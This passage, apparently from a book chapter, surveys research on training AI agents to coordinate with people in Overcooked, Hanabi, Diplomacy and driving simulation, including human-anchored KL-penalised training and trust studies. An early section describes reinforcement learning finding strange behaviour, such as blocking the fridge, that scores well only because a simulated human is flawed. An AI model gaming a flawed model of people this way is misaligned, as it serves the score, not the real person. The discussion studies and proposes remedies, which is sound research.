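The advantage over self-play was smaller with real people than with the test clone. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In the Cramped Room, self-play agents always carried soup along the same path, even when somebody was standing in it, and people learned to get out of the way. A frozen clone can't learn this, so testing with one exaggerates how badly an inflexible agent works with people.

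The result with people also depends on which games the analysis includes. The researchers excluded 41 games, many of them because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what it would do. Without those games, the advantage over self-play had a p-value of .01, meaning that a gap at least that large would arise about 1 per cent of the time if there were no real difference. Including them raised the p-value to .06. Excluding them makes sense for measuring cooperation, but Ana may well test the robot in the same way, for example by standing in front of the stove.

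### When the simulated partner is wrong

Carroll and colleagues also tested a *planner*, a program that calculates its moves in advance instead of learning them by trial and error. It did well when it had an exact model of the test clone. When it planned for the training clone but played with the test clone, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing, even though the two clones had learned from similar people in the same kitchen.

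The researchers removed all randomness from the planner and the clones to keep the calculations manageable. This made such loops more likely, because nothing could break a loop once it started. Even so, the experiment shows that an agent can perform poorly when it relies completely on a fairly accurate model of a person.

Reinforcement learning can also find behaviour that scores well with the clone only because the clone is wrong. Suppose the robot could learn 900 ordinary ways of sharing the kitchen, each worth 100 points with Ana, and 100 strange ones, each worth 60. The clone is accurate in ordinary situations, so its scores for the ordinary methods are typically off by only 2 points. Nobody on the film did anything strange, so its scores for the strange methods are typically off by 30. If these errors follow a bell curve, the best ordinary method will score about 106 with the clone and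 the best strange one about 135. Training will therefore select the strange method, which earns only 60 with Ana.

The strange method might be to block the fridge, because the cloned Ana happens to respond by handing over her plate. Longer training makes the robot more likely to find such methods, because the search is more thorough. Carroll and colleagues suggest repeatedly retraining the clone on new games between people and the current agent, so that the clone learns what people really do when a robot blocks the fridge. The designers could also keep the robot's behaviour close to human play, as Hu and colleagues did in Hanabi.

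A human model built from theory might hold up better in situations nobody has recorded. Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*, studied a choice between a joint plan that pays only if both people take part and a safe option. Suppose Ana and the robot each get 10 points if both start a risotto, nothing if they start one alone, and 5 for making toast instead. Joining in is worthwhile if the chance that the other will too is above

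(5 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.5

The robot faces the same decision, so Ana also has to consider whether it expects her to join in, whether it thinks she expects it to, and so on. Krafft and colleagues reduced this chain to a single level of shared confidence. A perfectly rational player always joins in once that confidence is high enough, but in their model a person joins in with a probability equal to the confidence. At a confidence of 0.7, Ana would join in seven times in ten and make toast the other three. This model matched data from earlier experiments better than three alternatives did, and simulations suggested that it might help agents coordinate with people. It doesn't require recordings from Ana's kitchen, but it covers only one kind of decision.

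### Training without human data

Carroll and colleagues considered whether the clone helped only because it was less predictable than a self-play partner and led the agent into more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, but accepted that enough variety might recover most of the performance lost with self-play.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to supply that variety with a method called *Fictitious Co-Play*. They trained 32 self-play agents separately, from different random starting points, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it acted more or less at random, another when it reached half its final score, and a third at the end of training. This gave them 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. They then froze these partners and trained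 a new agent to do well with all of them.

Including untrained and half-trained partners in the new agent's training more than doubled the number of soups it delivered with a cloned human, from an average of 4.7 per game to 10.6. Adding more self-play agents also helped, up to a point. The average rose from 8.4 soups with 4 of them to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

By training with an untrained network, the agent learns that a partner may fail to do its share, and what to do then, even though the network doesn't make the mistakes a person would. At least in this game, experience with unreliable partners mattered more than an accurate copy of human errors.

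Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with different types of agent, for a bonus of 10 cents per soup delivered. People delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with the others, including one trained with a behavioural clone of human players. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. They clearly preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to a self-play agent, but their preference for it over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = .047).

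Another comparison is more favourable to human data. People delivered about as many soups with the clone-trained agent as with one from a group of 32 agents that had learned by playing with one another, but they preferred the clone-trained agent (p = .003). Learning from people may have made it more pleasant to work with, which the score didn't measure.

The Fictitious Co-Play agent also became more human-like in one respect without learning from people. In kitchens with two pots, it used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. Training with varied partners can produce a habit that people share because it is practical.

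This study is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without practising with a human model, but the comparison put agents trained with a human model at a disadvantage. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and divided them between the training clone and the test clone. Carroll and colleagues had about three times as many, although Strouse and colleagues noticed no difference in how well the clones played. Human data also played a small part in the new agent's design, because the researchers chose a group of 32 after testing different sizes with the cloned human.

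### Making partners more varied

Training partners from different starting points doesn't guarantee that they will behave differently. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all their self-play partners in a version of *Overcooked* mostly fetched onions. An agent trained with them by Fictitious Co-Play never put an onion in a pot when paired with new partners, and it scored zero with the least compatible of them. Similarly, a robot that had practised only with cooks who chop would leave the chopping to Ana, even if she wanted to lay the table.

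Teiletche and colleagues had a language model describe different ways of playing and write a program for each one. An agent trained with these programs took on any kitchen job its partner left undone. It averaged 31 points with its least compatible partner, but the standard deviation across training runs was 45. The test partners were also simple programs, and the researchers say a study with people is still necessary.

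Designers can also generate new partners from recorded games. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, describe one such method, GAMMA, which other researchers introduced in 2024. A neural network learns to summarise a player's behaviour as a short list of numbers (16 in Kang and colleagues' version) and to reproduce that behaviour from them. Changing the numbers produces a new partner. Suppose one number reflected how fast someone cooks and another which way they walk round the table. A network trained on a fast cook who walks clockwise and a slow one who walks anticlockwise could then generate a slow cook who walks clockwise. A small collection of human games might therefore supply many plausible partners, although some combinations of numbers might produce partners unlike any real person.

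Kang and colleagues' own method creates variety by making parts of the game unattractive. They choose a situation, such as standing at a particular spot, and train a partner that loses points for getting into or close to it. The partner still has to make soup, so it finds another way. Blocking something essential, such as the only supply of plates, would produce a useless partner. The method therefore estimates how much each block would lower the score, ΔV, and chooses blocks with a probability proportional to

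exp(−β × ΔV)

At first β is 0, which makes every block equally likely. By the end of training it is 1, and a block with a 3-point penalty is about a twentieth as likely as one with no penalty.

The researchers tested agents with partners from the same training run and with partners trained separately by the same method. The table gives average scores in two kitchens.

| Training method | Ring, same run | Ring, separate run | Circuit, same run | Circuit, separate run |
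|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 287 | 41 | 158 | 32 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 159 | 166 | 103 | 107 |
| GAMMA | 143 | 142 | 66 | 74 |
| State blocking | 333 | 316 | 246 | 168 |

Self-play agents lost most of their score when paired with an unfamiliar partner. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play or GAMMA lost nothing, but they scored lower than self-play agents did with familiar partners. Agents trained with state blocking scored highest with both familiar and unfamiliar partners, so an agent doesn't always have to give up skill to become flexible.

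In another task, four agents have to spread out to four destinations, and even with so few agents there are 24 possible conventions for who goes where. Self-play agents scored 990 with familiar partners and 77 with unfamiliar ones. Fictitious Co-Play raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to 236, while state blocking raised it to 957. Fictitious Co-Play's training partners came from ten self-play runs, so if each run settled on one convention, they covered at most ten of the 24.

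### Changing the kitchen as well as the partner

In all these *Overcooked* experiments, the agents practised in the kitchens where the researchers later tested them. A household robot has to cope with a new kitchen as well as a new cook. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, describe how other researchers trained a self-play agent in many computer-generated kitchens in 2025. It learned to work with people even though it had only played with itself. Varied kitchens discourage some arbitrary habits, because a convention such as "always use the top pot" is useless if the next kitchen has its pots somewhere else.

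Self-play in varied settings doesn't fully prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simpler game, in which two agents have to meet at one of two goals. The agent trained this way coped with new goal positions but did worse with an unfamiliar partner. When both the goal positions and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners as well as varied settings.

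For *Overcooked*, the researchers trained six partners in generated kitchens and saved each at three stages of training. They then trained a new agent with these 18 partners, also in generated kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what the game would look like one step later. This depends partly on what the partner does, so the prediction task encourages the agent to learn about its partner. Performance dropped clearly when the researchers removed this task.

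The trained agent adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it was holding an onion and could add it to a pot that already contained two or to a nearer pot that contained one. With a skilled partner, it used the nearer pot, because it could rely on the partner to finish filling that pot. With a weak partner, it more often walked to the fuller pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

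Zhang and colleagues tested six types of agent with 73 people, each of whom played one game with every type in one of two kitchens. The new agent scored highest with people in both kitchens, even though it had trained in neither and four of the other agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others, and said it got in their way less often.

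### Other recent tests with people

In Kang and colleagues' study, 40 people played one-minute games with seven types of agent in all five standard kitchens. The agent trained by state blocking had the highest average score in every kitchen. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for coordination. But the researchers had tuned its settings separately for each kitchen, which may have given it an advantage over the other methods.

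*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* describes an agent that first chooses one of five or six "skills" and then acts according to it. The skills can all end up doing the same thing, so training adds a reward for making them different, measured by the KL divergence between the distribution of actions under one skill and the average distribution over all of them. For two skills used equally often, the reward is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if one always goes clockwise and the other always goes anticlockwise, and zero if both always go clockwise.

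The researchers compared this agent with an earlier one that also used skills. They trained both with varied self-play partners, then tested them with a model cloned from human behaviour and with 24 real people.

| Kitchen | Earlier agent, clone | New agent, clone | Earlier agent, people | New agent, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93 | 149 | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66 | 124 | 136 | 198 |
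| Coordination Ring | 78 | 97 | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 35 | 44 | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 25 | 35 | 20 | 35 |

With people, the new agent scored between 30 and 75 per cent more than the earlier one, depending on the kitchen. The table also shows that scores with the clone ranked the two agents correctly in all five kitchens, but were a poor guide to their scores with people. They were too high for both agents in the Coordination Ring and much too low in Asymmetric Advantages. Designers could therefore use a clone to choose between two robots, but couldn't rely on it to predict how well either would do with Ana.

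| Study | People | Types of agent | Highest score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | 3 | Trained with a cloned human |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | 5 | Trained with self-play partners of varied skill |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 7 | Trained with partners that avoid certain situations |
| *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination* | 24 | 2 | Trained to use distinct skills |
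| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 6 | Trained with varied partners and kitchens |

In every study, the researchers' own method came first. No experiment has included all three of the winning methods from 2026, so nobody knows which is best. None of the 2026 studies included an agent trained with a single cloned human. These studies are good evidence that methods without human data have improved a great deal since Fictitious Co-Play, but they don't show whether adding human data would improve these methods further.

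### When human data still help

*Overcooked* suits training without human data because the reward is known exactly and the agent can practise for billions of steps. People also differ mainly in how skilled they are, which jobs they take and which way they walk, and artificial partners can differ in the same ways. For tasks with these features, training with varied artificial partners is probably enough, so designers can avoid the expense of recording people.

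Human data become more valuable as the number of possible conventions grows. If a task involves 20 separate two-way choices, such as passing on the left or the right, there are over a million combinations. Artificial partners can't cover them all, but a few hours of film would show which ones people use. An agent might still learn to adapt to each choice separately, but it would have to adapt during the task and keep Ana waiting.

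Human data also matter when the reward leaves out something people care about. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method could produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach a task. For example, if the robot earns points only for finished dishes, all its artificial partners will hurry too, and none will stop to taste the sauce or talk. Human data clearly matter for language, where Suh and colleagues' chatbot assistants benefited from practice only when the simulated user had learned from real people's messages.

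Carroll and colleagues suggest including several human models in a varied group of training partners. Each model could be inaccurate, as long as together they covered the range of human behaviour. Such a group would also make it harder for the agent to exploit one model's flaws, because a trick that worked on one partner would often fail with the others.

Frozen partners, however varied, don't learn from the agent, whereas Ana will change how she cooks once she knows the robot's habits. An agent trained only with frozen partners has had no chance to discover that pausing, or always using the same shelf, would help her learn those habits. To practise this, it would need a simulated Ana who learns as people do. Designers could build one only from a theory of human learning or from records of people getting used to a robot.

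## Rewarding results while staying close to human play

An anchor policy can discourage a robot from exploiting flaws in a simulation of Ana or settling on conventions the real Ana has never seen. How much human behaviour the robot keeps depends mainly on the size of the penalty for departing from the anchor.

### The anchored objective

Let h(a) be the probability that people take action a, according to the anchor policy, and π(a) the probability that the robot takes it. Q(a) is the action's *expected value*, the average reward that follows from it. The robot chooses its probabilities to make this total as large as possible:

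Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log [π(a) / h(a)]

The first sum is the robot's average reward. The second is the KL divergence of its policy from the anchor policy, and λ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

At the best policy, the robot can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. A little extra probability on action a changes the total at a rate of

Q(a) − λ log [π(a) / h(a)] − λ

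so this rate must be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = h(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The robot therefore starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the action's value, and grows faster when λ is small.

Suppose 20 per cent of people start the rice on time, 80 per cent start it late, and starting on time earns 1 more point. The odds of a person starting on time are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. At λ = 1, the robot multiplies these odds by exp(1) ≈ 2.72, so its own odds of starting on time are 0.68, a probability of about 40 per cent. The table shows how this probability changes with λ and with the number of points at stake.

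| Extra points for starting on time | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 23% | 27% |
| 1 | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 5 | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 1 point at stake, the robot prefers starting on time only if exp(1/λ) is more than 4, so λ must be below about 0.72. More generally, it departs from a human habit when the gain is larger than λ times the natural logarithm of how many times more often people choose the habit than the alternative.

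The anchor therefore preserves human errors that barely reduce the reward and corrects those that reduce it a lot. This is a sensible compromise for a robot that shares a kitchen. If Ana expects the rice to go on late and nobody minds, the robot gains little by surprising her, but if the delay would ruin dinner, the robot should start the rice on time.

All this depends on the robot's value estimates being right. If its simulator wrongly gives late rice an extra point, then at λ = 0.5 the robot would start the rice late 97 per cent of the time, more often than people do. The rule can distinguish a mistake from a preference only by these estimates, so a wrong one can make a shared error worse.

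The anchor protects better against wrong values for actions that people rarely take. Suppose people block the fridge once in a thousand dinners. At λ = 0.5, the simulator would have to overvalue blocking it by about 3.5 points before the robot preferred that to what people normally do. The anchor therefore discourages strange tricks that work only on a simulated partner.

### How an anchor selects a convention

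In self-play, an action's value also depends on what the robot's copy does. Suppose two robots meet at the narrow end of the kitchen and earn 1 point if both pass on the same side. The expected score for passing on the left is then the probability that the other robot also passes on the left. Without human data, the robots can do just as well by both passing on the right.

Suppose 90 per cent of people pass on the left, and the robots repeatedly adjust to each other under the anchored rule. At λ = 0.25, they end up passing on the left almost every time, even if they start by passing on the right. At λ = 0.1, robots that start mostly passing on the right keep doing so, because the pull towards human behaviour is too weak to break a convention that already works.

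The robots need the human data only to choose between the two conventions that would earn full reward. They don't have to learn to walk from it or copy the 10 per cent of people who pass on the right.

### Search that stays close to human moves

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to agents that search through possible moves before they act. This family of methods became known as *piKL*.

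Maia's creators had found that adding search made its predictions of human chess moves worse. Jacob and colleagues used a search that gave more weight to Maia's own probabilities, and the predictions improved. For players rated around 1900, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent. For players rated around 1100, it rose only from 51.1 to 51.3 per cent, and it fell to 47.4 per cent when the search gave Maia's probabilities much less weight. So search can help to predict people's moves, but only if it doesn't find too many improvements that they would miss.

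Anchored search also made the models much stronger. In chess and Go, models using it won more than 85 per cent of games against the same models without search. Both versions sampled their moves, so part of the advantage probably came from search avoiding the occasional terrible move.

The researchers then turned to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A player's units can support another player's, and winning without cooperation is very hard. In the *no-press* version, players can't talk, so they have to show through their moves whom they want to cooperate with.

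A player's final score lies between 0 and 1, so useful values of λ are small. With λ = 0.1, anchored search predicted people's orders about as well as a clone did and scored 1.4 times as much in games against copies of the clone. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5 per cent more than search with no anchor and also predicted people's orders better. It makes sense that staying slightly closer to human play helped in a game where success depends on what the other players expect.

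### Why Diplodocus expects more human error than it makes

If an agent applies the same λ to everyone, it must either expect too much skill from people or play too weakly itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) dropped the single λ in their agent Diplodocus, described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*.

On each turn, Diplodocus considers up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player. It then simulates many rounds of choices. In each round, it draws a λ for every player, usually from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and works out how someone with that λ would respond to the choices in earlier rounds. At the end, it chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001.

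Suppose 80 per cent of people leave a unit in place and 20 per cent use it to support a neighbour, although support would raise their final score by 0.01. A player with λ = 0.1 gives support about 22 per cent of the time, while one with λ = 0.0001 practically always does. Diplodocus plans for the possibility that other players won't give support, but it doesn't make that mistake itself. It also simulates itself with the full range of λs, because the other players don't know which player is the agent and will expect it to behave like a person.

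Training an agent to play a best response to a clone has a similar aim, but a clone makes some terrible moves that people would avoid, and the agent may learn to rely on those moves. Diplodocus uses the anchored rule, so it models even players who stay close to human habits as avoiding very damaging mistakes.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. An equal share of the score among seven players would be about 14 per cent. The table gives the agents' ranks among the 43 people and agents who played at least five games. The ranks are based on ratings that adjust for the strength of the opponents and the country each player controlled.

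| Agent | Assumption about other players during training | Rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 1 | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 3 | 26% ± 4 |
| Best response to a clone | Copies of the clone | 6 | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 32 | 13% ± 3 |

Human data clearly mattered, because both versions of Diplodocus scored about twice as much as DORA. The evidence that Diplodocus was better than the best response to a clone is weaker, since each agent played only 50 games with people and the margins of error overlap. The gap was much larger in games against a mixed group of other programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 per cent and the best response scored 18 per cent.

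Three expert players also judged the agents' moves without knowing which agent had made them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

The researchers also trained an agent that started from a clone and then learned freely, without a penalty. Its moves became less and less like people's as training went on. Diplodocus-High, by contrast, improved its score while still predicting human moves well.

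### Three uses of the anchor in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues combined cloning, a simulated partner and an anchor in their Hanabi agent. In Hanabi, a team can score up to 25 points, but its third mistake ends the game with a score of zero.

The researchers first cloned players from about 240,000 games on the website BoardGameArena, in which the average score was 15.9. Two copies of the clone averaged 19.7 when they always took the most likely action. The researchers then improved the clone with anchored search, generated 250,000 new games in which players had different λs, and trained a second model on them. Designers could set this model's λ to simulate players of different strengths. Two copies averaged 21.8 points at the setting closest to the original clone and 22.7 at the furthest.

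They then trained a best response to these simulated players. At each step, it took the action with the highest

Q(a) + λ log h(a)

The researchers set λ to only 0.1, so if people chose one action four times as often as another, the less common one needed to be worth just 0.14 points more to become the most probable action under the anchored rule. The anchor mainly decided between actions of nearly equal value, which kept the agent from confusing people for a tiny gain.

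When playing with people, the agent also used search to catch serious mistakes in situations unlike those in its training. This search was anchored to the best response, with λ = 2, so it changed the agent's move only when another looked much better.

In the first experiment with people, 56 volunteers each played with a human expert, an ordinary best response to a clone, and the new agent, in random order. Nobody knew who their partner was, and partners couldn't talk or practise together beforehand. The table gives the average scores.

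| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The other two volunteers had only just learned the rules. Both agents did better with the whole group than the human experts did, but experts did best with one another. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts have learned a few well-known sets of conventions and can quickly recognise which one a partner is using. Most players in the agents' training data were less experienced, so the agents had seen less expert play. The difference between the two agents was too small to be reliable.

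In the second experiment, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. They averaged 22.2 points with the new agent and 21.2 with the ordinary best response (p = .097). They got a perfect score in 32 per cent of games with the new agent and 23 per cent with the other (p = .058). Both differences favour the new agent, but neither meets the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance. The researchers didn't test the new agent's three parts separately with people, so it isn't clear how much of any improvement came from the anchor.

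### A common test for Hanabi agents

Experiments like these are expensive and hard to repeat. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* offers simulated players that any researcher can use for testing.

Its creators cloned players from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live, where people follow a set of strategies called the H-group conventions. In two-player games with a copy of themselves, the clones scored zero in 11 to 18 per cent of games, usually because a few bad moves had ended the game. The researchers then trained each clone by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from its original policy. After this training, the two-player clones scored zero in no more than 0.1 per cent of games, and their average scores rose by 3 to 4 points, to about 23.

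This extra training made the proxies slightly worse at predicting people. They matched 63 per cent of human moves in two-player games, 3 to 8 percentage points lower than before. But they gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played. This is good evidence that the proxies kept the general style of human play. The researchers had not yet tested the proxies with real people, so they couldn't say whether an agent that does well with the proxies also does well with people.

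Researchers entering the challenge can train on 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games. The full dataset and the proxies stay private, and each agent plays 1,000 test games. The table gives the average scores of the first entries.

| Method | Human data | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Public games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
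| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Self-play anchored to a clone | Public games | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | General text | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Clone | Public games | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Best response to a clone | All games | 22.6 | 18.8 |

*Off-belief learning* makes an agent interpret its partner's past moves as if a specified reference policy had produced them, which discourages private codes. Without using any human games, it came first among the two-player entries. DeepSeek-R1, a general language model from 2025, played only 100 games in each version because of cost.

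Anchored self-play did poorly with two players, even though the creators had used nearly the same method to make the proxies. But they had over 50 times as many two-player games as the public dataset, and a clone trained on that smaller dataset was a very weak anchor. A best response to a clone of the full dataset scored 22.6, close to the 22.8 that the proxies scored with each other. Human data was therefore very useful in large enough amounts, but none of the first methods made good use of a small amount.

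### Using written conventions as an anchor

By November 2026, a new method had improved on off-belief learning with the challenge's proxies. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, used written conventions instead of recorded games. They gave language models a description of the basic H-group conventions and had each model write, test and revise a program that played Hanabi. They then trained a neural network by self-play, with a penalty for giving a low probability to the program's move:

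penalty = −λ log π(the program's move)

Because the program always chooses a single move, the penalty is λ times the KL divergence between the program's policy and the network's. The researchers set λ to 0.2.

The table gives average two-player scores with the challenge's proxies and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that Hanabi players had programmed to follow the same conventions.

| Agent | With the challenge's proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
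|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program written by GPT-6 Astra | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Self-play anchored to that program | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The anchored network did better than both the program and unanchored self-play. The program supplied conventions that other players would understand, and practice made up for the program's weaknesses. The network scored higher when paired with Will-Hanabi than two copies of Will-Hanabi did together (21.1).

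These figures come from the researchers' own tests, not the challenge's official leaderboard. Off-belief learning scored 21.0 in the original challenge but lower in these tests, so that 21.0 isn't directly comparable with the new method's 21.8. Its very low score with Will-Hanabi also shows the risk of judging an agent by one kind of simulated person. Chirra and colleagues didn't test their agents with people either.

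Written conventions have an advantage over recordings because they describe what players are trying to do, without their mistakes. If Ana could explain that she always passes on the left, the robot wouldn't need hundreds of films to learn it. But many habits are harder to put into words, like the skill the crane operators couldn't explain.

### Human-anchored driving

Drivers also depend on conventions, and they must predict one another within seconds. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained a model to imitate human drivers in 200 short traffic scenes, about 30 minutes of driving. They then trained simulated cars by self-play while keeping their behaviour close to the model's. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and nothing otherwise. The simulator removed cars that crashed or left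 the road.

In the training scenes, where the same policy controlled every car, the anchored agents reached their destination 93 per cent of the time and collided 3 per cent of the time. Unanchored agents had the same success rate and collided 4 per cent of the time. The anchor made much more difference when the researchers put one agent into new scenes where the other cars repeated the recorded movements of human drivers.

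| Policy | Reached its destination | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44% | 19% | 14% |
| Self-play | 67% | 7% | 27% |
| Anchored self-play | 76% | 9% | 15% |

The anchor roughly halved collisions with the recorded drivers. The anchored cars also stayed about 60 per cent closer to the paths people had taken in the training scenes, and the researchers noticed that these cars left more space around other vehicles.

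The recorded actions included many mistakes. When the simulator replayed the recorded actions exactly, cars left the road more than 12 per cent of the time. Some of these errors may not have been the drivers', because the researchers had to work out steering and acceleration from the cars' recorded positions. The anchored agents left the road only 2 to 4 per cent of the time in the training scenes, so they had learned to ignore most of the bad actions. But a heavier penalty for departing from the human data made them leave the road more often, as the anchored rule predicts, because they kept more of the errors in that data.

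Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the formula at the start of this section:

Σ h(a) log [h(a) / π(a)]

Reversing the penalty can change how often the robot makes mistakes. In the rice example, it would start on time 45, 65 and 81 per cent of the time at λ = 1, 0.5 and 0.25, instead of 40, 65 and 93 per cent. The difference is greater for more serious errors. If starting on time were worth 5 points more than starting late, at λ = 0.5 the robot would still start late about 8 per cent of the time, instead of less than 0.1 per cent. The reversed penalty grows without limit as the robot's probability for any human action approaches zero, so the robot keeps some probability on every mistake people make. It would avoid starting late here if it always took its most likely action instead of sampling. Jacob and colleagues, who used both directions of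 the penalty in different games, found that the direction mattered less than having some reasonable anchor.

### How much driving data an anchor needs

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger anchor, a large model trained on Waymo's recorded traffic. The anchor had data on the whole scene, while each car it helped to train had data only on its own surroundings. The researchers scored realism between 0 and 1 by comparing the cars' speeds, interactions and use of the road with recorded driving. Self-play scored 0.710, self-play anchored to a simple clone scored 0.716, and SPACeR scored 0.741. The best pure imitation model scored 0.766, but it was about 50 times larger than SPACeR's and ran about a tenth as fast.

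Training on reward corrected many of the anchor's faults, so the anchor's quality mattered less than one might expect. When Chang and colleagues replaced the anchor with a small model that scored only 0.636 itself, the trained cars still scored 0.732.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues returned to simple clones but gave the cars much more practice, the equivalent of about 63 years of driving. They also took away a point for crashing or leaving the road. The table gives results on 10,000 new scenes with recorded human drivers and counts only collisions the agent caused.

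| Method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.725 |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.755 |

Thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, though the cars left the road more often. Using 30 hours didn't reduce at-fault collisions further or improve realism. Ten minutes was too little, because total collisions rose from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent even though at-fault collisions fell to 1.4 per cent.

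The anchored cars' collisions were also less severe. The study measured severity by how much a car's speed changed on impact, and the risk of serious injury rises substantially when that change exceeds 15 miles per hour. This happened in 23 per cent of the unanchored cars' at-fault collisions and 2 per cent of the anchored cars'.

Part of the improvement came from slowing down. The reward was slightly higher if a car reached its destination sooner, so the unanchored cars hurried, finishing in an average of 38 steps. The anchored cars took 64 steps, kept greater distances and gave way at junctions, although none of these habits were written into the reward. Driving at a human pace was one of the useful things the cars learned from people, even though it would look like an error if judged by the reward alone.

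The imitation model had the highest realism score but caused more than twice as many collisions as the anchored cars. Chang and colleagues point out that realism scores can reward mistakes. If a faulty recording shows a car leaving the road, an agent scores higher for doing the same, and it can lose points for taking a safe route that the recorded driver didn't choose.

All three driving studies used recorded or simulated drivers, not people who could respond to the agent. A recorded driver can't brake when the agent does something unexpected, so some collisions might not happen on a real road. A recorded driver also can't misread the agent's intentions and swerve, so the tests might miss other collisions. In the 200 hardest scenes that Cornelisse and colleagues selected, the anchored cars' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent, although they still did better than cars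 using the other methods.

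## Whether people trust human-like agents more

Anchoring simulated cars to human behaviour reduced their collisions with recorded drivers, but the work did not test whether people would trust the cars enough to ride in them. Designers often expect people to trust an agent more if it acts as they do. This is difficult to test, partly because studies use the word "trust" to mean different things.

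### Four things that studies call trust

Suppose the robot is clearing the table and reaches for a wine glass. Ana's *stated trust* is how much she says she trusts the robot when asked, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Her *preference* is which of two robots she would rather work with. Her *reliance* is whether she lets the robot take the glass or picks it up herself. Her reliance is *calibrated* if it matches the robot's competence, so that she steps in when the risk is too high and not otherwise.

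*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) studied a robot that cleared objects from a table and a person who could step in before it picked one up. If the person stepped in, the pair earned nothing for that object.

| Object | Points if the robot succeeds | Points if it fails | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | Any |
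| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | Above 67% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | Above 75% |

The last column follows from the points. If the robot succeeds with probability p, letting it take the glass earns an average of 3p − 9(1 − p) points, which is positive only if p is above 0.75.

The researchers measured stated trust with four survey questions and reliance by counting how often people intervened. The robot never dropped anything in these experiments, so every intervention lost the team points. One version of the robot went straight for the glass, which was worth the most. The other used a model of how trust changes, learned from 222 earlier participants. It cleared the three bottles first, so people could see it succeed before it touched anything breakable.

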